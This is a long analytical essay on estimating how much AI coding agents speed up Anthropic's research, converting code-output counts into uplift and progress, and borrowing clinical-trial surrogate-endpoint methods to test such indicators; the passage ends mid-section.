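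The growth of Anthropic's code gives some reason to doubt that wordiness is the main explanation. Output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period. Wordiness could explain the later growth only if newer models were much wordier than older ones, and Kwa's impression is that they are not.

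Another possibility is that the extra code works but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. People do such things because they now take little effort. The CES function already allows for some of this, since extra code loses value quickly when σ is low, but it relies on people stopping when their time would be better spent elsewhere, and they may not stop because building things with an agent is fun.

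Kwa also tried a model in which AI speeds up routine code much more than high-stakes code, such as the code for large experiments. The uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7, or to between 1.8 and 2.1 after a correction for wordiness. The uplift could also be higher than the basic calculation suggests, because that calculation assumes AI gives no help with other work. A speedup of only 1.3 there would raise the estimate from 2.83 to 3.2. Some help seems likely, given an AI safety project described by the think tank IFP that involved proposing and testing hypotheses. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent.

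Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 for the uplift and thought a value below 2 unlikely. Others at METR disagreed. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought an uplift of 2 was plausible but that Kwa had drawn too much from one metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and about half of what remains after correcting for that has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, and the formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also worried about which people the figure covers.

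In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt made a separate guess in April that was close to Rush's, putting the uplift at about 1.55 with low confidence. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, that would require 2.4 times as much useful code, but the raw count for the quarter just ended was 5.8 times the baseline. So the dispute is mostly about how much of the new code is useful. Anthropic could investigate this by taking a sample of human and AI code, removing every line that does nothing, and asking researchers which of the remaining programs they ever used.

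### From uplift to speedup

Greenblatt's rough formula for the second link is another Cobb-Douglas function, with computing power for experiments as the other input. Algorithmic progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Kwa calculated that doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5, which corresponds to about 12 times as much code. This explains how Anthropic could say in April that AI's contribution was "well short" of doubling its pace even if its researchers were getting more than twice as much done.

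Kwa's conversion covers only algorithms, while Redwood Research also accounts for larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to these runs, and faster researchers do not make them larger. The overall pace is therefore one third plus two thirds of the algorithmic speedup. Doubling it requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 5.3 and about 28 times as much code. Anthropic's threshold concerns progress in aggregate capabilities, so 28 is the better figure to compare with it.

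| Code per person | Researcher uplift | Speedup of algorithmic research | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4x (8x, corrected for wordiness) | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 8x | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 12x | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 28x | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 45x | 6.7 | 2.85 | 2.2 |

Greenblatt considers labor exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace requires an uplift of 3.7 if the exponent is 0.7 and 21 if it is 0.3.

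Other forecasters convert uplift into progress differently. According to Greenblatt, the model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, needs an uplift of about 8 to double the pace. Anthropic wrote in April that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed. Its staff survey had given a figure of 4, so this would mean about 40. Greenblatt was very skeptical, and under the formula above an uplift of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. At β = 0.5, uplifts of 5.3, 8 and 40 correspond to 28, 64 and 1,600 times as much code. A company that had not chosen its conversion in advance could conclude from almost any code figure that it was still below the threshold.

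### At 45 times as much code

Taken at face value, Anthropic's third-quarter figure of 45 times as much code implies an uplift of √45, or 6.7, and algorithmic research 2.85 times as fast. The company's pace would therefore have more than doubled, as the last row of the table shows.

That conclusion is much weaker than the calculation for 8x, because the stability that Kwa found was a coincidence of the number 8. For values of σ close to 1, changing σ by a small amount Δσ changes the logarithm of the uplift by about

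β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × Δσ.

The term in square brackets is zero when *M* equals *e*², or about 7.4, so at 8 the elasticity hardly matters. At 45 the term is about 40 times as large as at 8. Solving the full equations for both figures shows what happens:

| Elasticity σ | At 8x: coding speed per hour | At 8x: time spent coding | At 8x: uplift | At 45x: coding speed per hour | At 45x: time spent coding | At 45x: uplift |
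|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7 | 550x | 4% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8 | 45x | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9 | 23x | 96% | 12.2 |

At 8x, all three elasticities imply an overall pace of about 1.5 times normal. At 45x, they imply 1.7, 2.2 and 3.0. So whether the same code count puts Anthropic over its threshold depends on a number nobody has measured.

Lowering σ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the uplift almost in half, but it also implies that people code about 550 times as fast per hour. It would be rash to rule out the low elasticity only because that figure sounds absurd. It is measured per hour of a person's attention, so an engineer who spends ten minutes setting up agents that then work all night could reach a very high figure. Kwa thought it reasonable to assume that people code less than 23 times as fast, but that was for the second quarter.

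If σ really is 0.5, the code count is also close to the end of its usefulness. Even unlimited code could not raise the uplift from coding above 4, because other work would become the limit. Code could rise from 45 to 1,000 times the old level while uplift rose by less than 10%. The count would become less informative as it rises, which is also when people would be watching it most closely.

Records of how researchers spend their time would help more than a better count of code. In the three cases, researchers would now spend 4, 50 or 96 percent of their time on coding, and a company could tell these apart in a week. The records would have to count time spent instructing and checking agents as coding. The method assumes that people allocate their time sensibly, so it would overestimate σ if they were coding for fun.

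### Working backward from a doubled pace

The calculation can also run backward from METR's estimate of a doubled pace. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it. Researchers' labor is only one input to better algorithms. If labor and experimental compute matter about equally, the uplift to labor has to be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or between 4 and 9.

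Cotra then raises the estimate because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. A company that has been progressing at double speed for months needs more and more labor for each further advance, but its human staff grows no faster than before. Cotra therefore suggests an uplift of around 10 today, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12.

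The forward calculation gave 2.8 from the second quarter's code and 6.7 from the third quarter's. The later figure is closer in time to METR's assessment and falls in the middle of Cotra's initial range. This agreement is mildly encouraging because one estimate starts from code and the other from benchmark scores. But the forward range at 45x runs from 3.7 to 12.2 depending on elasticity alone, so it was almost certain to overlap with Cotra's range of 4 to 10.

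Even more of the code could be worthless if AI caused only part of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, estimate from METR's figures that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. Greenblatt's formula converts 1.7 into an uplift of 3.7 and about 14 times as much code. More than two thirds of the code behind the 45x figure could therefore be worthless, and the figure would still be consistent with the estimated effect on progress.

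A better check is to measure the middle of the chain directly. In METR's pilot with a fixed research task, people using Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6. Anthropic probably had Opus 4.6 in the last quarter of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the baseline. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, at the end of a quarter in which code per person was 8 times the baseline. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, uplift should have risen between those quarters by a factor of √(8/2.5), which is also 1.8. The match is probably partly luck, since the task was to make a script run faster, which involves far more coding than most research. More trials on tasks that involve less coding could show whether the formula works.

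The backward argument also has to rule out a common cause. A larger training run produces a more capable model, which scores higher on benchmarks and also writes more code. Code and progress would then rise together even if the code contributed nothing. Mythos may be such a case, as dprkay suggested. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that it cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests a model about five times as large. Timing offers a partial test, because code that Mythos wrote could have improved only later models. If code speeds up research, the rise in code should come before the rise in capability, whereas a larger model would produce both at once.

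### Does computing power hold research back?

Both directions of the calculation assume that labor can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. Most of that computing power goes to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that companies also use it to run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. If researchers cannot make progress without more computing power, a large uplift may only lengthen the queue for chips.

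Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports AI researchers' views on how much abundant AI labor would speed up their field. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already backed up waiting for compute, so extra labor would not bring enormous speedups.

The effect on the chain could be large. If labor and compute follow a CES function with the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45, but an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1, a labor uplift of 6.7 with fixed compute would speed up algorithmic research by a factor of only 1.9 instead of 2.85. Even infinite labor could not raise that factor above 2.2. Doubling the overall pace requires a factor of 2.5, so AI could not double it without more experimental compute.

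Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from company data. They reasoned that because chips have become much cheaper relative to salaries, companies' reactions show how well compute and labor replace each other. The two are substitutes if a company responds by buying much more compute per employee, and complements if it keeps the ratio nearly fixed. The data covered 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

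Their baseline estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which means that labor easily replaces compute. But an experiment that was informative for a small model in 2016 may provide little information about a model thousands of times as large, so they also measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. With this measure, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

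The data cannot show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used one third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their headcounts mix researchers with other staff, and many of the salaries come from job postings and similar sources. They also did not assume that AI did any of the research in those years, so the study shows at best how well human labor replaced compute.

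In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with as much compute as today's leading AI companies but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make far less progress should also expect a company with a vast number of fast automated researchers to make far more.

This is a good argument against the view that only compute matters, but it does not show that the gains continue. If labor and compute are complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers working at a tenth of the normal speed would make 17 percent of normal progress, compared with 28 percent under the Cobb-Douglas function. Researchers working at ten times the normal speed would make only twice the normal progress, compared with 3.5 times under Cobb-Douglas. Intuitions about slow companies cannot show which function is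 right about fast researchers, because progress falls sharply under both when researchers are slow.

Low elasticity is also hard to reconcile with the growth in compute. AI companies have far more compute than they did a few years ago. If more researchers would have been useful then, the compute added since should have made room for much more labor. It would be a strange coincidence if extra labor had stopped being useful just as AI began to supply it.

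Later work has not settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. It expresses more confidence that diminishing returns would not stop an acceleration once AI did all of the research. The test is whether a quantity *r* exceeds 1, which would mean that research labor grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Central estimates of *r* for three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9, but they rest on limited data and simplified models.

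*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates several shortages that could weaken the feedback from better models to better algorithms: human labor, compute for experiments, compute for running the agents, and compute for training. A company that relieves one shortage could then be limited by another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI can replace human thinking if research tasks are complements, but leaves bottlenecks in experimental and training compute to future research. So not all recent models of automated research include the constraint that most of Forethought's researchers put first.

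METR's assessment is the most direct evidence against a tight bottleneck, since METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration at Anthropic. But a company can avoid a bottleneck by adding compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to increase its R&D compute in proportion. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to less than half. The exponents above give a similar result. If labor and compute rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55 percent of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55 percent of 80 is 44. METR's finding about training compute does not resolve the question because it does not cover compute for experiments.

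Whether the added compute counts as an effect of AI depends on why Anthropic added it. If the company moved chips into research because agents could now make good use of them, AI indirectly caused that part of the speedup too. If the company would have added the chips anyway, that part of the speedup is due to the chips, not AI. The distinction matters for the attribution clause in Anthropic's threshold. It also matters for forecasts, because a company can keep improving its agents but will eventually run out of chips to move. Dated records of Anthropic's chip orders and internal allocations would help separate the two cases, since agents cannot be the reason for chips that the company committed to research before it had those agents.

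## Testing an indicator within one experiment

So far the evidence linking code to progress has come from whole companies, where a larger model or more chips can raise both at once. An experiment can avoid that problem. A company with 180 research teams could draw lots to decide which half gets a stronger model, while the rest keep the current one. After six months, it would measure how much code each team had merged per engineer, and a panel that didn't know which teams had the stronger model would score each team's research progress.

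This company's figures are all invented. Teams with the stronger model merged 1.0 unit more code and made 0.40 units more progress than the others, where a unit is the standard deviation (the typical spread) among teams with the same model. Within each half, teams that merged one unit more code also made 0.30 units more progress on average. The company wants to know whether it can judge its next model by the code count without waiting for the panel.

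### Prentice's definition and criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal answer to this question in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). He required that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. If the amount of code met this requirement, the company could test whether the stronger model changed it and draw the same conclusion about progress.

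Prentice deliberately limited the definition to whether there is an effect, because a criterion that also covered the effect's size would have been harder to apply. This limits its use for a trigger such as Anthropic's, which depends on whether progress has doubled.

Prentice also turned the definition into conditions that can be tested with data. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) lists four. Let *Z* be access to the stronger model, *S* the code, *T* the progress, and *f*(*T* | *Z*) the distribution of progress among teams with a given kind of access.

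1. *f*(*S* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*S*): access changes the amount of code.
2. *f*(*T* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*T*): access changes progress.
3. *f*(*T* | *S*) ≠ *f*(*T*): a team's code helps to predict its progress.
4. *f*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *f*(*T* | *S*): for a team whose code is known, access tells us nothing more about progress.

The fourth condition is the key one. Progress under either model is an average over all the possible amounts of code:

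*f*(*T* | *Z*) = Σₛ *f*(*T* | *S* = *s*, *Z*) × *f*(*S* = *s* | *Z*).

If the fourth condition holds, *Z* drops out of the first factor, so access can affect progress only by changing the distribution of code. If that distribution stays the same, so does progress. An indicator that met the condition could therefore never miss an acceleration.

It could still give a false alarm. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed data on 1,000 patients, half of them treated, with a three-level surrogate. At the three levels, 20, 50 and 80 percent of patients reach the true endpoint, whether or not they are treated. The treatment cuts the number of patients at the middle level from 300 to 100 and adds 100 to each of the other two. The surrogate changes a great deal, but 280 of the 500 patients in each group reach the true endpoint. Similarly, a stronger model could push average teams toward very high or very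 low code counts without changing overall progress.

Prentice stressed that an indicator is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs, but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, code output might be a fair indicator when testing the effect of a better coding agent, but useless when testing a model that helps researchers choose experiments.

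Defining the indicator also involves a trade-off, which Prentice illustrated with breast cancer screening. For "advanced cancer" to stand in for death, its definition must be broad enough that women without it are at minimal risk of dying of breast cancer, but narrow enough that women with it die at the same rate whether or not they were screened. A company that counts only production code will miss progress that comes from experimental scripts. If it counts everything, it will include low-value code that a stronger model makes easy to produce, so the same count will represent less progress for teams that have that model.

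Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet the standard. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, patients in the treatment group had lower blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less, but coronary deaths did not fall as expected. Prentice noted that the benefit of reducing a risk factor may take a long time to appear. The benefits of code can also take time to appear, and a six-month trial might end before they do.

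### Why a non-significant result proves nothing

To check the fourth condition, the company compares teams that merged the same amount of code. Access raised the amount of merged code by 1.0 unit, and each unit is associated with 0.30 units of progress, so code accounts for 0.30 of the 0.40-unit difference in progress. The remaining 0.10 is the adjusted effect of access, which should be zero if the condition holds.

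With 180 teams, the standard error of the adjusted effect would be about 0.15, and its 95 percent confidence interval would run from −0.19 to 0.39. The interval includes zero, so the adjusted effect is not significant and code passes the test. But the upper end is nearly the whole effect of access, so code might account for all of the progress or almost none of it.

The first three conditions require a difference, which a large enough trial can show, but the fourth requires that there be no difference, and a trial may fail to find one because it is too small. Almost any indicator would pass in a trial with 20 teams. If the estimates stayed the same but the trial had 1,600 teams, the standard error would be 0.05, the interval would run from just above zero to 0.20, and code would fail. A company that wanted to approve its favorite indicator would therefore have a reason to run a small trial.

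Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, call a non-significant adjusted effect a rather weak form of validation, since it shows only that the data are "not inconsistent" with the condition. The test is better at rejecting bad indicators, but even then it depends on a statistical model, and they recommend first checking whether the treatment changes the relation between indicator and outcome. This could happen here, because if the stronger AI model writes wordier code, each line of code from a team that uses it will be worth less.

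The company could instead decide beforehand how large an adjusted effect it is willing to ignore, and require the whole confidence interval to lie inside that margin. This rightly requires evidence that the effect is small enough to ignore, but it takes a lot of data. With a margin of 0.10 in either direction, the company would need about 1,500 teams even if the estimate happened to be exactly zero.

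*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline for trials, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. That seems right. The criteria make clear what a company is assuming when it relies on an indicator, even when it cannot prove the assumption.

### The proportion explained

Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the effect the indicator explains:

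proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect).

For the invented company this is 1 − 0.10/0.40, or 75 percent. An indicator that met Prentice's fourth condition would score 100 percent. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting an indicator only if the lower end of the confidence interval was above a chosen level, such as 50 or 75 percent.

One test of the method used data from a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men with high cholesterol. The drug reduced heart attacks and coronary deaths, with an estimated effect of −0.261 on the log-odds scale. Adjusting for the men's cholesterol after one year halved the effect to −0.131, so cholesterol explained about 50 percent of it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 591 percent. The interval was so wide that, even after following the men for an average of 7.4 years, the investigators could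 conclude only that cholesterol explained some of the benefit.

The interval is so wide because the proportion is a ratio whose denominator, the effect on the outcome, is uncertain. When that effect could be close to zero, the ratio could take almost any value. At the invented company, if both effects have a standard error of 0.15 and the two estimates are as correlated as in the cholesterol trial, the interval around 75 percent runs from 37 to 266 percent. With 1,600 teams, it would narrow to between 59 and 99 percent.

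Freedman and colleagues concluded that the unadjusted effect should be at least four times its standard error. Even then, an indicator that explained the whole effect would have only about a 25 percent chance of being shown to explain at least three quarters of it, though it would have a 92 percent chance of being shown to explain at least half. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that researchers who can measure a treatment's effect on the true endpoint that precisely hardly need a surrogate.

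The figure can also fall below 0 or exceed 100 percent, so it is not really a proportion. Suppose the stronger model raised code by 1.0 as before but raised progress by only 0.20. Subtracting the 0.30 that code predicts would leave an adjusted effect of −0.10, and code would "explain" 150 percent of the effect. If the stronger model instead lowered code by 1.0 and still raised progress by 0.40, subtracting the predicted −0.30 would give an adjusted effect of 0.70 and a proportion of −75 percent.

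Buyse and Molenberghs showed where these odd values come from. When both measures are in standardized units and normally distributed, the proportion explained equals one quantity divided by another:

- the association between indicator and outcome among people who had the same treatment, here 0.30;
- the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the indicator, here 0.40/1.0.

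They recommend reporting the two separately. A single trial can often measure the first, the individual-level association, well, but it usually gives a poor estimate of the second, which describes what the treatment does. Their data came from a trial of the drug interferon in 190 patients with a disease that destroys central vision. After adjustment for treatment, patients who had lost two lines on an eye chart by six months had about 19 times the odds of having lost three lines by one year. The early loss explained an estimated 45 percent of the drug's effect, but the interval ran from −30 to 435 percent. With ten times as many patients, the interval would have been 22 to 75 percent.

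The result also depends on the scale. Freedman and colleagues give a case in which the indicator explains 50 percent of the effect when it is measured in log odds and 73 percent when it is measured in excess odds. A company should therefore decide before the trial whether to analyze code and progress as amounts or as logarithms.

Later versions rely less on a particular regression model. *Doubly-robust evaluation of high-dimensional surrogate markers (2020)* calculates the effect that would remain if the indicator had the same distribution in both treatment groups. *Assessing Surrogate Heterogeneity in Real World Data Using Meta-Learners (2025)* lets the proportion vary between subgroups, which would matter if code explained most of the gain for engineering teams but little of it for theorists. Neither change reduces the uncertainty in the denominator.

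### Three explanations for the same 75 percent

Even a very precise estimate of 75 percent would be hard to interpret, because the company randomly assigned access to the model but not the amount of code. The three invented companies below would all report that access raises code by 1.0 and progress by 0.40, and that the adjusted effect is 0.10.

| Company | Effect of access through code | Effect of access by other routes | Why code seems to explain 75 percent |
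|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0 | The code count is noisy |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | It does explain 75 percent |
| C | 0 | 0.40 | Talented teams write more code and make more progress |

Even a perfect indicator can fail Prentice's fourth condition if the company measures it badly. At company A, useful code is responsible for the whole gain, but a quarter of the variation in the count among similar teams is noise. The noise lowers the slope between the count and progress from 0.40 to 0.30 per unit, so adjusting for the count removes too little of the gain. Freedman and colleagues had the same worry about cholesterol, which varies within a person from one measurement to the next.

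At company C, code contributes nothing to progress. Among teams with the same model, half of the variation in code comes from talent and half from luck, and each unit of talent adds 0.60 units of progress. A team that merges one more unit of code is therefore half a unit more talented on average, so it makes 0.30 units more progress. Adjusting for code makes the stronger model appear to contribute less than it did, because a team that merged as much code as its rivals without that model was probably more talented to begin with.

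The three companies correspond to three causal diagrams in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*. In the first, the treatment's whole effect on survival passes through the surrogate. In the second, part of it does. In the third, the treatment affects the surrogate and survival independently. Randomizing the treatment does not distinguish them because adjusting statistically for a surrogate is not equivalent to controlling it in an experiment, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

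### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis tries to separate the routes by defining them as comparisons between hypothetical situations. Let *T*(*z*, *s*) be the progress a team would make with access *z* and an amount of code *s*, and let *S*(1) and *S*(0) be the code it would merge with and without the stronger model. Then, averaging over teams,

indirect effect = *T*(1, *S*(1)) − *T*(1, *S*(0)),

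direct effect = *T*(1, *S*(0)) − *T*(0, *S*(0)).

The two add up to the total effect of access. No company can observe *T*(1, *S*(0)), the progress of a team that has the stronger model but merges only the code it would have merged without that model. To estimate it, a company has to assume that it has measured everything that affects both code and progress, and that access does not change any of those things.

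Both assumptions are doubtful in AI research. A company can account for some of the effect of talent, but not all of it, by recording each team's progress before the trial. The other assumption fails if the stronger model suggests better experiments, since that would change both how much code a team needs and how much progress it makes.

A company can at least calculate how strongly hidden talent would have to affect progress to change the conclusion. If talent accounts for half of the variation in code, as at company C, and each unit of talent adds *c* to progress, the true effect of a unit of code is 0.30 − *c*/2. Code would then account for half of the gain instead of three quarters if *c* were 0.20, and for none of it if *c* were 0.60.

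A better approach is to randomize twice. Within each group, the company could randomly choose half of the teams to receive extra help with reviewing and merging code. If the help increased their code output but not their progress, the company would have evidence that more code does little to speed up progress. This works only if the help affects progress through code output alone. Good reviewers also catch mistakes in experiments, so it would be safer to limit them to reviewing and merging code.

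### Sorting teams by how they would respond

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a different solution, called principal stratification. It groups teams by the pair of code counts they would have with and without the stronger model. Access does not change which pair a team has, so comparing teams within a group is fair, unlike comparing teams that ended up with the same code count.

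If the invented company divides code counts into high and low, it might have three types of team. The last two columns give two possible effects of access on progress.

| Type of team | Share | Code without → with access | If gains occur only where code rises | If every team gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | 20% | High → high | 0 | 0.40 |
| Always low | 30% | Low → low | 0 | 0.40 |
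| Responders | 50% | Low → high | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| All teams | 100% | | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the first case, code meets the requirement of causal necessity, which means the treatment affects the outcome only where it also affects the indicator. In the second case, half the teams gain without any change in code, so an observer who relied on code would miss their progress.

The company cannot tell which case it is in, because it observes each team with only one of the models. A team with the stronger model and a high count could be a responder, or it could be a team that would have had a high count anyway. For some starting levels of progress, the two cases produce identical averages in every group the company can observe.

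Gilbert and Hudgens use a curve or surface showing how well effects on the indicator predict effects on the outcome. They found that researchers can estimate it if they have a characteristic measured before the trial that predicts the indicator. The natural choice for the company is each team's earlier code count, which would let it estimate what the team's count would have been with the other model. This works only if earlier counts predict later ones well and the company makes further assumptions about how earlier code relates to progress. The company could also give the remaining teams the stronger model after the trial and record their code then, if it assumes that nothing else has changed.

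The table also relies on two assumptions. One is that access never reduces the amount of code a team writes from high to low, which may be wrong because a stronger model could solve the same problem in fewer lines. The other is that a team's results don't depend on which other teams have access. Teams that share a codebase break this assumption whenever they use one another's bug fixes.

Marshall Joffe and Tom Greene connected these methods in 2009 by dividing them into two families. Methods in the first family estimate the treatment's effect on the indicator and the indicator's effect on the outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the field, notes that Joffe and Greene placed Prentice's criteria in this family, and the proportion explained and mediation analysis follow the same logic. Methods in the second family test whether the treatment's effect on the indicator is associated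 with its effect on the outcome. Principal stratification examines this association for individuals, and studies that pool many trials examine it across treatments.

The choice between them depends on whether the company wants to detect acceleration or cause it. Even at company C, the amount of merged code could indicate acceleration, as long as later models kept raising merged code and progress in the same ratio. But a manager there who set a target for merged code would not speed up progress.

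### The surrogate paradox

In the Epogen trial, a drug improved patients' blood counts but raised their death rate. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, which Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. They showed that the paradox can occur even with surrogates that meet several of the accepted formal criteria.

A simple equation is enough to produce it. Suppose that at another invented company

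progress = 0.5 × code − 0.8 × access,

and that access raises code by 1. The extra code adds 0.5 to progress, but access takes away 0.8 in some other way, perhaps through errors that spoil experiments. Progress therefore falls by 0.3. Six teams might look like this:

| Model | Code | Progress | Average progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Stronger | 2, 3, 4 | 0.2, 0.7, 1.2 | 0.7 |

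Within each group, the amount of code correlates perfectly with progress. Across all six teams, ignoring which model they used, the correlation is still 0.62. The stronger model increases the amount of code, and teams with more code tend to make more progress, but the stronger model slows progress.

The paradox can also occur in reverse. If access lowers merged code by 1, because the stronger model writes shorter programs, but speeds up research by 0.8 in other ways, progress rises by 0.3 while the indicator falls. Someone who tracked only merged code would conclude that research was slowing down.

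In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three possible causes of the paradox. One, shown in the table, is a direct effect on the outcome that opposes the effect through the indicator.

Another source is confounding. Suppose each extra unit of code lowers progress by 0.2, but talented teams merge more code and also make more progress for other reasons, so the observed relation is still +0.3. A model that had no direct effect on progress but added one unit of code would then reduce progress by 0.2.

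Finally, the treatment may change the indicator in one set of teams, while a higher indicator would raise progress only in a different set. Suppose the stronger model adds two units of code per team in half of the teams, where each extra unit lowers progress by 0.1 because nobody has time to maintain it. In the other half, each extra unit would raise progress by 0.5, but the model cannot help with their work and adds none. Averaged over all teams, access to the model adds one unit of code and an extra unit would raise progress by 0.2, yet access lowers progress by 0.1.

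The company can exclude the paradox by assuming that none of these sources is present. That means assuming that nothing unmeasured affects both code and progress, that access does no harm by routes other than code, that access shifts the distribution of code upward throughout, and that more code never slows progress. The last three assumptions are far stronger than claims about averages, which are what most companies would report. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that testing a surrogate within either of Joffe and Greene's families does not fully exclude the paradox.

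Some harm may be tolerable if the indicator's own effect is large enough. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities (2016)* shows that the surrogate's average effect on the outcome must exceed a certain threshold, not just be positive. In the equation above, with a direct harm of 0.8 and one extra unit of code, each unit has to add more than 0.8 to progress for the total to be positive, but it adds only 0.5. A company that does not know the direct harm can instead ask whether a harm greater than 0.5 is believable. Rates of undetected bugs and failed experiments would help to answer that.

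### What carries over to the next model

The company with 180 teams can judge the model it tested without the code count, because it measured progress directly. Access raised progress by 0.40, so a large enough trial could rule out the paradox for that model. The trial could also rule out using code as a complete substitute for progress, if a clear adjusted effect remained after the company corrected for noise in the count. A flat code count alongside a clear rise in progress would be even stronger evidence against using code this way.

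Predicting the next model's effect on progress is much harder. The relative effect was 0.40, so each extra unit of code came with 0.40 extra units of progress. If the next model raises code by 3 units, the forecast is 1.2 units of progress. But with 180 teams, the 95 percent confidence interval for the relative effect runs from about 0.11 to 0.70, so the forecast could range from about 0.3 to 2.1 units.

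That range still assumes a constant relative effect. Buyse and Molenberghs warn that the relative effect may change with the size of the effect on the surrogate, and that even a formally validated surrogate is questionable when a new treatment works differently from the old ones. Both warnings apply to AI models, because the next model may increase code output far more than any before it and may also be the first that is good at choosing experiments.

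The trial also compares teams within one company, but the outcome that matters is the pace of the whole company. While only half of the teams have the stronger model, they can run extra experiments on chips that the other teams leave idle. Once every team has it, they will compete for the same chips, and each may gain less. Adding teams to the trial would not solve this problem or show whether the relative effect holds for other models. To test whether it holds, the company needs trials of several models, each of which adds one more pair of effects to compare.

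## Testing an indicator across many experiments

After ten trials, each of a different model, a company can plot each model's effect on merged code against its effect on progress and see whether the models that raised merged code most also raised progress most. If the two effects correlate closely enough, the company can estimate an eleventh model's effect on progress from its effect on merged code.

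Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues worked out how to do this for drug trials in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (2000). Researchers now commonly use their method to assess surrogates when they have patient-level data from several randomized trials. The method keeps the individual-level association that Buyse and Molenberghs had proposed for a single trial, but replaces the relative effect, a ratio from one trial, with a line fitted through the results of many trials.

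### The two-stage model

In the first stage, the analyst estimates both effects in each trial separately. For team *j* in trial *i*, let *Z* be 1 if the team has the stronger model and 0 if it does not. Then

code: *S*ᵢⱼ = *m*ᵢ + αᵢ*Z*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

progress: *T*ᵢⱼ = *n*ᵢ + βᵢ*Z*ᵢⱼ + *u*ᵢⱼ.

Here *m*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ are the averages for teams without the stronger model, and αᵢ and βᵢ are its effects on code and progress. The last terms, *e* and *u*, are how far a team is above or below the average for its group. They give the individual-level association:

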